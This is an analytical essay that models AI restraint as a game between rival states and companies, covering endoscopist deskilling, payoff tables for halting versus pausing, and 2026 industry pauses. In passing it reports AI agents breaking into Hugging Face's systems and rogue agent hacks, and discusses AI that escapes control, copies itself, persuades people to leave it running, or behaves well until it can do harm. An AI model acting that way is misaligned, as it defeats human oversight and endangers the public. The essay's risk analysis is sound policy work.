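Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the AI's introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found growths in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations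 before its introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the AI caused that drop, halting reduces detection by more than a clinic would have forgone by never adopting the system. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. A clinic that never adopts AI forgoes those 8 points, while one that adopts it, and whose doctors then become 6 points worse without it, loses 14 points by switching it off. The 8-point and 6-point figures come from different clinics, so their sum is only an illustration.

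Critics doubt that the Polish doctors lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists their objections: the patients before and after differed, the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and two other measures did not fall significantly. The difference in patients is the weakest objection. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but it included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The two other measures are a stronger objection. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could explain a change over so short a period.

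A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a halt. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

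| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once AI is gone altogether. If so, it would add little to the harm from a long halt. The trial does not rule out a lasting loss, since its margin of error allows for a fall of roughly five points among the experienced doctors. But those doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so their L on this measure was about zero.

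Everyone in both studies had learned the job without AI, so neither study shows what would happen to people who had only ever done it with AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews some experiments on learners. In one, school pupils with unrestricted AI help did better on mathematics practice problems but worse than a control group once they had to work alone. A tutoring version designed to guide pupils largely avoided this harm. In another, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. None of these experiments shows a lasting loss, but they suggest that L could rise as people who learned to work without AI retire, even if nobody loses skills they already have.

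### Who loses, and who notices

Even when a halt would benefit a country as a whole, its government may not order one. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a halt would cost 1,000 firms £1 million each and give 50 million people a reduction in risk worth £100 each. The total benefit would be £5 billion and the total cost £1 billion. But each firm would have reason to spend heavily on lobbying against the halt, while few people would go to a meeting for the sake of £100. People abroad would be safer too, but they have no vote in the country that bears the cost.

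Olson's argument applies best when dependence is moderate. If nearly everyone relies on a system, the people who would lose from a halt are as numerous and scattered as those who would gain, so they are no better able to organise. But they can still vote, and they will know whom to blame for an immediate loss, while nobody can point to the disaster that the halt prevented. When a whole society depends on AI, the timing and visibility of the losses may therefore matter more than how concentrated they are.

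The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so switching off a service is harder to accept than forgoing a new one of the same value. People also gamble to avoid a certain loss. In an experiment the two published in 1979, 92 percent of participants preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble was worse on average. Leaving an AI system on is a similar gamble to avoid the certain loss of halting it.

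People who want a halt can also take some hope from the same research. Given a choice between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83 percent took the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance. So voters might accept a halt that means a small loss for each of them and protects them from an unlikely disaster. Loss aversion also applies to the disaster. In the worked example, two governments with an L of 5 were in an assurance game. If they gave the lost service double weight and counted everything else at face value, they would act as if L were 10, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma. If they also gave double weight to the expected harm from a catastrophe, they would be in an assurance game again.

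Only some of these pressures change what a country would lose. A halt does more damage if people have reorganised their work, lost skills or closed the alternatives. Concentrated losses leave the national total the same but change the payoffs of the officials who decide, since they could lose their jobs over a halt. A country can therefore be in an assurance game while its leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma or even deadlock. Loss aversion and reluctance to write off past spending mostly change how people perceive the payoffs, although someone who loses a companion or a livelihood may well suffer more than someone who never had one.

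Compensating the firms that lose most could change the officials' payoffs without making the country less dependent, but a real loss of service shrinks only if people have something else to use.

### Why a costly halt need not be a prisoner's dilemma

Large losses from halting don't make it a prisoner's dilemma unless both sides would still rather halt together than both keep running their systems. The larger the losses, the harder that preference is to show. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a study of coordination failures, treats arms races as dilemmas partly because mutual restraint would benefit every state.

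For halting to be a prisoner's dilemma, a rival must also gain from the halt. If a tax office switches off the AI that answers its letters, no foreign tax office benefits. The government has to weigh a backlog of letters against a danger, and although that may be a hard decision, it has no opponent. But an air force that switches off its planning system may give an enemy an advantage, and a company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a competitor. The rival may also become safer, as in the worked model.

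The four works that make the case for this view supply different parts of what it needs:

| Work | What is restrained | Is restraint costly? | Does a rival gain? | Is joint restraint better for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Further development | Yes | Yes, a state that slows alone may fall behind | Yes, the risks probably outweigh the immediate costs |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Handing work and decisions to AI | Yes | Yes, competitors displace those who resist | Yes, since the alternative may be a permanent loss of human influence |
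| Sienicki and Sienicki | A running system | Yes | Not part of their argument about shutdown | Not compared |
| *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* | A running system | Yes | Only in passing | Not compared |

The two works about switching off a running system mainly show that doing so causes losses. The two that include both a rival and a shared interest in restraint are about building or adopting AI. Barnett's account is closer to an assurance game than to a clear prisoner's dilemma, because its states would probably agree to lasting restraint if they were confident that their rivals were restraining themselves too.

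The argument about rivals reasonably extends from adoption to halting. If a firm loses business by refusing to adopt AI, it should also lose business by giving AI up, and perhaps more quickly if its staff are out of practice. Armed forces should likewise fall behind their rivals. The claim that everyone would prefer joint restraint is harder to extend. Barnett judges that the dangers of further development outweigh the drawbacks of stopping it, but that comparison leaves out the loss of services people already use. Sienicki and Sienicki note that shutting down a system can create a greater hazard than the one it removes. If a joint halt would do that, the parties would be better off all continuing than all halting, which makes the situation a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

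The best substitute for one company's AI system is often its rival's. If one company halts alone, its customers can switch to the rival, so they lose little and the rival gains a lot. If both halt, customers can't switch to either system. Users therefore lose more in a joint halt than in a lone one, although the worked model assumes that L is the same whatever the rival does. Easy switching gives each company a strong reason not to halt alone, but it doesn't protect society from the losses of a joint halt.

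The argument for a prisoner's dilemma is therefore most convincing when dependence is substantial but people could still manage without AI. Two armies that use AI to plan repairs, but still have officers who can do the planning, might both prefer a joint halt, while each fears that halting alone would give the other an advantage. If neither army still had such officers, both might prefer to keep using AI despite the danger.

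## The case that shared catastrophe keeps restraint an assurance game

A party that carries on alone may win its rival's customers or gain a military advantage, but it cannot escape a catastrophe that strikes everyone. Some writers therefore argue that a large enough shared danger removes the temptation to carry on alone, leaving two rivals in an assurance game. Their argument is about the race to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost all mental work. Nobody depends on such a system yet, so anyone who applies the argument to switching off a system already in use has to add the loss of its services.

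*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls this danger a public cost because a superintelligence that escapes control threatens its developer as much as the rival. A missile mainly harms the country it hits, and the country that built it has only retaliation to fear. The essay also contrasts superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's physicists knew what they were building, and a bomb that worked as designed endangered its target. The first developer to build a superintelligence could get every capability it wanted and then be the first to discover that the system pursued aims the developer never intended.

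### How likely doom has to be

Writers on AI risk have reduced the argument to a single inequality. Suppose two states each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, catastrophe follows with probability p and does harm H to each state. Otherwise the builder gains W and its rival loses something. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

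A state whose rival refrains gets 0 by refraining too. By building, it gets (1 − p) × W − p × H. It will therefore refrain if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as

p > 1 / (1 + H/W).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes an assurance game once the probability of doom passes 10 percent. The threshold is 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

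The payoffs on either side of the 10 percent threshold look like this, with W = 1, H = 9 and a loss of 1 for the state that comes second:

| Probability of doom | R (neither builds) | T (build alone) | S (refrain alone) | P (both build) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Assurance |

The harm of losing the race does not appear in the inequality, although it dominates public debate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red. But a state cannot lose to a rival that has stopped, so this fear gives it no reason to build alone. The fear does mean that a state must be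 more confident of its rival's restraint before refraining itself. With a 20 percent probability of doom and the payoffs in the table, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to refrain. If losing were as bad as doom, that threshold would rise to 80 percent.

The result depends heavily on how much people value winning. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save them, or who wants their own values to shape the whole future, might consider winning as good as doom is bad. That person would build alone at any probability of doom below 50 percent.

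The most important assumption is that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence either defeats any later one or prevents anyone from building it. A second project then adds no danger, so a state that stops alone gains no safety, and the game can be harmony only if doom is certain. If both systems ran, each with an independent chance of causing doom, stopping alone would remove part of the risk. With H at nine times W, a state would then refrain even while its rival was building, provided p was above about 11 percent. The assumption may therefore make restraint look harder than it is.

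The inequality also uses the same p whether a state builds alone or in a race. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objects to treating the danger as a fixed chance and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that its size depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. This dependence may help a joint effort to build slowly, but it can also restore the temptation to carry on alone, because a state whose rival has stopped can take its time. Suppose the probability of doom is 20 percent in a race but 8 percent for a lone, careful builder. Building alone is then worth 0.2, slightly more than the 0 for joint restraint. Refraining while the rival builds is worth −1.64, more than the −1.8 for racing. The game is now chicken, in which each state prefers to build carefully while the other refrains.

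### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel and colleagues model several conditions that the simple inequality leaves out. One state may be ahead, the winner's advantage can range from nothing to everything, and both states may be unsure what it takes to build superintelligence. They measure the harm from losing control, C, relative to the value of a safe win, so a C of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good.

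Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses has none. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys could support a wide range of figures. Median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 percent, while the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent in an older survey.

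The model can produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both states race |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is an assurance game. Between two evenly matched states there is no Subversion, and the formulas in the paper's appendix give these boundaries:

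| Conditions | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7 instead of 1) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

A close race is dangerous because that is when cutting corners most affects who wins. In the first row of the table, a state that races against an equally capable but pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A leader already 99 percent likely to win would gain less than one percentage point by racing, a small gain for a 15 percent risk of losing control. A laggard that far behind would still race if C were below about 4, but near parity both states are tempted to race. Uncertainty about the technology reduces this temptation because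 it makes cutting corners less likely to decide the race. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the racing state's chance of winning from 82 to 68 percent.

The threshold of 1.6 is well below that of the simple inequality, which, with a 15 percent probability of doom, requires doom to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The gap arises mostly because a pausing state in this model keeps working, more slowly and with full precautions, and may still win. If two equal states both pause, each keeps an even chance of winning safely. A pause that really stopped development would remove that chance, so C would have to be larger for the pause to hold.

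Whether real governments are above the threshold depends on what they believe C is. Roussel and colleagues point to signs of growing concern, including the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. These show that people worry about losing control, but not how they weigh that risk against the benefits of winning. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk.

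### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two premises held by people who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing would still be reckless. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give a few people enough power to overturn democracy at home.

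A state that cares only about survival therefore has no reason to build unless it expects its rival to do so. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They have in effect set W close to zero in the inequality above, so almost any probability of doom satisfies it.

Some leaders see AI as more than a threat to survival. When technology executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Duster (2026) reports in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. For a leader who wants the prize as well as safety, W is well above zero, so the danger has to be correspondingly greater to keep restraint an assurance game.

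Fear can still start a race in a trust dilemma. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent risk that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections lowered the second risk to less than 10 percent, it would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman add that the inspections need not be perfect, because states need less trust when racing is much worse than joint restraint. In the earlier example with W = 1 and H = 9, when the probability of doom is 11 percent, just above the threshold, a state must be 90 percent sure that its rival will refrain. It needs to be 44 percent sure when the probability of doom is 20 percent, and only 11 percent sure when it is 50 percent.

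### Carrying the argument over to halting

A state that carries on alone with a system in use keeps its service as well as gaining an advantage over its rival. If doom would destroy both, the threshold becomes

p > 1 / (1 + H / (W + L)),

where L is the switching-off loss and W is now the advantage of being the only party still running a system. With W = 1, it works out as follows:

| Harm of doom | L = 0 | L = 2 | L = 8 |
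|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Dependence raises the threshold probability of doom, but greater harm lowers it. For any finite L, a large enough harm makes even a small probability sufficient. People who fear human extinction can therefore accept the whole case for a prisoner's dilemma, including the lost skills and vanished substitutes, and still think that two well-informed governments would keep to a joint halt. But this holds only if the governments believe in the danger and halting removes it.

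The assumption that only the winner's system matters also fails here, because systems in use run side by side and none finishes first. The earlier worked model therefore uses separate probabilities of catastrophe for one running system and two. In this example, two governments rely on national AI systems for their hospitals, ministries and armed forces. A catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm to each country. A country that halted its system would lose 20 units of service, plus a further 10 to its rival if it halted alone. All copies run in government data centres, so a joint halt would remove the danger entirely. Both governments estimate the yearly risk at 5 percent with one system running and 6 percent with two.

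The first row below shows their payoffs. The other rows change one fact each.

| What the governments believe | R (both halt) | T (run alone) | S (halt alone) | P (both run) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 5% or 6%, and halting removes all of it | −20 | −40 | −80 | −60 | Assurance |
| The risk is a tenth as large | −20 | 5 | −35 | −6 | Deadlock |
| The risk is 5% or 6%, but halting removes half | −50 | −45 | −85 | −60 | Prisoner's dilemma |

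The argument holds in the first row. If a government's rival halts, the government would lose twice as much by keeping its AI running as by halting too, even though halting would hurt its hospitals. It should halt if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to halt as not.

In the second row, the hospitals are the same and, as far as anyone can tell, so is the danger, but the governments think a catastrophe is much less likely. Neither government would want a joint halt, however good the inspections. They would keep to one only if they thought that a single running system carried a yearly risk of more than 3 percent. If nobody depended on the systems, that threshold would be 1 percent.

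In the third row, the governments take the danger seriously but doubt that switching off their systems would end it. The greater the danger, the stronger this doubt may be. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, which might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running.

Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspections is harder to apply to AI systems already in use. They expect a ban on superintelligence to be verifiable because a project to build one would look different from ordinary AI work, and no part of the economy would rely on it until it succeeded. Inspectors watching its data centres would learn little about anything else. When a technology is used throughout society and its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to see more, and what they see is more sensitive. A government may then prefer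 to live with the danger rather than reveal that information. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, which includes widely used systems. Two governments could therefore be in an assurance game over a halt but have no acceptable way to assure each other that they are complying.

### When the system seems harmless

The people who would have to order a halt use the system or know people who do, and it works most days. People find it harder to keep believing that a familiar service is very dangerous than to keep believing this about a machine nobody has built.

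Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in controlling AI will make governments, companies and the public complacent. They compare this to nuclear weapons, where deterrence has not yet failed and states therefore behave as though it never will. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. Once a system is in use, officials have concrete evidence about that system, and it is reassuring.

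Suppose the officials' 5 percent estimate came from giving even odds to two possibilities, that the system carries a 10 percent risk of disaster each year or that it carries none. Five years without an accident should lower their estimate only to 3.7 percent, because a system with a 10 percent yearly risk has a good chance of getting through five years without disaster. The estimate would take about eight years to fall to 3 percent, where the joint halt stops being stable. But dependence would probably grow in the meantime. If the loss from switching off had risen from 20 to 30, the threshold would be 4 percent, and the estimate would reach it after four years without an accident.

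A record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety if the system might behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm. Officials can easily mistake a few uneventful years for proof of safety when the system saves them work every day.

A serious incident can reverse this quickly. Suppose that after eight quiet years the system does something that a dangerous system is ten times as likely to do as a safe one. The officials' estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous should jump from 3 percent to about 24 percent, higher than where it began, and the joint halt would be stable again even with the larger loss from switching off.

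Events in 2026 suggest that people do revise their estimates this fast. Martin describes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations) how a series of incidents and warnings moved the risk of self-improving AI from an abstract worry to the centre of public debate. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns.

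The politicians who responded were less alarmed. According to Duster, Trump called the warnings exaggerated, and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote. He also suggested that they feared liability for a damaging cyberattack. A company that expected to bear most of the harm itself would have reason to stop alone, as in a harmony game.

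Sacks's remark points to a difficulty for the counter-reply, because an incident changes the game only if both sides learn of it and draw similar conclusions. Suppose one of the two governments in the example believes the 5 and 6 percent figures, while the other believes figures a tenth as large. The doubter will keep its system running whatever its rival does, so the believer will too, since halting alone would leave it with −80 rather than −60. One doubter can prevent a joint halt, just as one very dependent party can. An incident inside one company's laboratory may convince only that company's managers. It may also involve a model that the public has never used, and officials can become afraid of that model without losing trust in the older one that runs their hospitals.

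## The case that pausing development is harder than halting a deployed system

Pausing development may be harder than halting a deployed system, even though nobody depends on a model that hasn't been trained. A company that halts a system may lose customers only for a while, but one that pauses development can give its rivals a lasting lead. The rivals' newer models may also help them build the next ones sooner. Writers on the AI race seldom compare the two directly, so most of the argument comes from their models of the race and from AI companies' public statements.

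A halt can also be partial. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Only its own researchers lost a tool. OpenAI restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly and cleared the remaining work case by case.

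Rivals can confirm without inspectors that a commercial service has stopped, because its customers notice at once. Training takes place in private data centres, where outsiders can misjudge what is happening. In mid-August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which was pausing some work, with Anthropic, which maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in late July. A halt is harder to confirm when the system is military, because an army's planning system has no outside customers to notice that it has stopped.

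### How large a prize creates a dilemma

Abraham and colleagues, in their model for RAND, a US research organisation, examine how much the prize for being first matters. Two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes effort away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will get there first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

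- A is the value of AGI to the country that builds it first.
- B is its value to the other country, which can still adopt the technology afterwards.
- x is the probability that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. It is less than 0.5.
- c is the expected harm to each country if either of them accelerates.

Two countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of winning, which gives these payoffs:

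| A country's own payoff | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). In return the country brings the harm c on itself and its rival. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

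(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the game depends on whether c is above or below that:

| c | R (both at baseline) | T (accelerate alone) | S (baseline alone) | P (both accelerate) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
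| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 | Assurance |

In this model, a country never benefits from holding back alone. If the other country accelerates, both still face the full harm, so the cautious country lowers its chance of winning without becoming any safer.

However, the baseline pace is milder than a pause. A cautious country keeps developing AGI and, in the example, still wins 30 percent of the time against an accelerating rival. A country that stopped altogether might have no chance, in which case x would be 0 and the gain from racing alone would rise to 40. A c of 25 would be too small to prevent a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone would bring 75, compared with 60 for a joint pause that ended with the two countries still level.

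The result also depends on how much a country loses by coming second. Abraham and colleagues count the benefits of spreading AGI through an economy as part of A and B, but acknowledge that a country could pursue those benefits separately. They cite evidence that China may care more about the widespread use of AI, while the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models. If the second country could adopt AGI quickly, B might be 60 rather than 20. The gain from accelerating alone would then fall to 8, and even a c of 10 would be enough for an assurance game. The case that pausing is harder therefore depends on one country winning the race and keeping its advantage.

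### Income while the race lasts

In the repeated version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p, and each country then collects an interim return. Each gets C if both kept to the baseline pace and D if both accelerated. If only one accelerated, it gets F and the other gets E. When AGI does arrive, the countries receive the payoffs in the first table and the game ends. If each country commits to one pace for the whole race, joint caution is stable when

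((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side is the net gain a lone accelerator expects when AGI arrives, weighted by how soon that is likely to be. The right side is the interim income it gives up each round by accelerating.

Income from deployed systems would enter through C and F. A pause leaves those systems running, so their income appears in both terms and cancels out, unless faster development attracts extra customers. Even a small gain from those customers can make joint caution unstable. With c = 25 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, the left side is −1, so the prospect of AGI alone would not lead either country to accelerate. But if both countries earn 5 per round from existing systems, and one that accelerated alone would earn 7, then C − F is −2 and joint caution is no longer stable.

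A halt removes the income from C but not from F. Suppose again that deployed systems earn 5 per round. The expected number of rounds before AGI arrives is p / (1 − p), so we can roughly compare what a country keeps by refusing to halt with what it gains by refusing to slow down. This comparison ignores the danger that either restraint would remove.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Income kept by refusing to halt | Expected prize gained by accelerating alone |
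|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 16 |
| 25% | 15 | 16 |
| 50% | 5 | 16 |

Slowing development is a greater sacrifice than switching off a deployed system once the chance of AGI passes about 24 percent per round. If a pause meant giving up the race completely, that threshold would fall to about 11 percent. Two people who agree about how much everyone relies on current systems can therefore still disagree about which restraint is harder, because one expects AGI soon and the other does not.

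These figures assume that a halt lasts until the race ends. A one-round halt would mean giving up at most 5. The comparison also counts only income, but a country whose hospitals could not function without AI would lose far more than its developers' sales.

Interim returns can also support cooperation. If AGI is far enough away, two countries can sustain joint caution with the grim trigger strategy described earlier, provided that each earns more in the meantime when both are cautious (C) than when both race (D).

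Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition in a more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's single-round game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do AGI-related "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. Sabotage matters to a country considering a pause because a rival could use the time to damage the pausing country's AI programme as well as to advance its own.

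### People in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people respond to this kind of prize. The 338 people analysed were recruited online and played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

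Unsafe development also earned more in each round, but the larger reward came at the end, when the player in front won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were tied. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

With this prize, a player who stays cautious does much worse if the rival does not. In a nine-round race between two otherwise cautious players, one who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize. Even in the group with the 90 percent maximum, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player's expected score rises from 59 to about 99, while the cautious opponent's falls to 8.6.

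Participants chose Unsafe often in every group. The researchers had predicted that the maximum risk and people's general attitudes to risk would both affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were slightly higher with each step ahead.

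No player had an existing service to lose, so the experiment cannot show whether people would find a halt easier than a pause. The finding about opponents is more useful because, if companies behave similarly, a pause that rivals can see may encourage them to hold back too, while a secret pause like Anthropic's would not.

### What developers ask for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, AI company employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories warn that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they do not ask any company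 to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as the classic prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' request fits an assurance game at least as well. Tools for confirming that everyone has slowed down are most useful in an assurance game, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do, since a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties.

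Anthropic's policy changed in a similar direction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. In its revised policy, Anthropic argues that one developer pausing while others continued without strong safeguards could result in "a world that is less safe". In June it became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

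In the RAND model, a country that holds back alone leaves the danger unchanged, whereas Anthropic argues that a lone pause could increase it by letting less careful developers take the lead. This argument gives Anthropic a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to continue once everyone else has stopped. By its own account, then, Anthropic is in an assurance game.

Outsiders have reason for doubt, though. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and nobody can test its willingness to join a coordinated pause until someone proposes one. Amodei's remark in November that stopping AI development is undesirable as well as infeasible makes it less likely that Anthropic would join a long pause.

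### Restraint without an agreement

OpenAI paused some training without waiting for its rivals. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer than the two-week pause it announced on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August, more than five weeks after the company disclosed the break-in, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued in the meantime.

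OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is separate from the cost of the pause. OpenAI's new monitoring will be a continuing expense. The company estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it covers, which a rival with less monitoring would not have to pay for.

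Rivals may have gained slightly on OpenAI. MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had also slowed work on its next flagship model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its competitors' pace of releases. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in, and said that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models in the same week.

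OpenAI was thus back at or near the front within weeks. But Anthropic also paused after the incidents of July, so this episode does not show what happens to a company that pauses while all its rivals continue.

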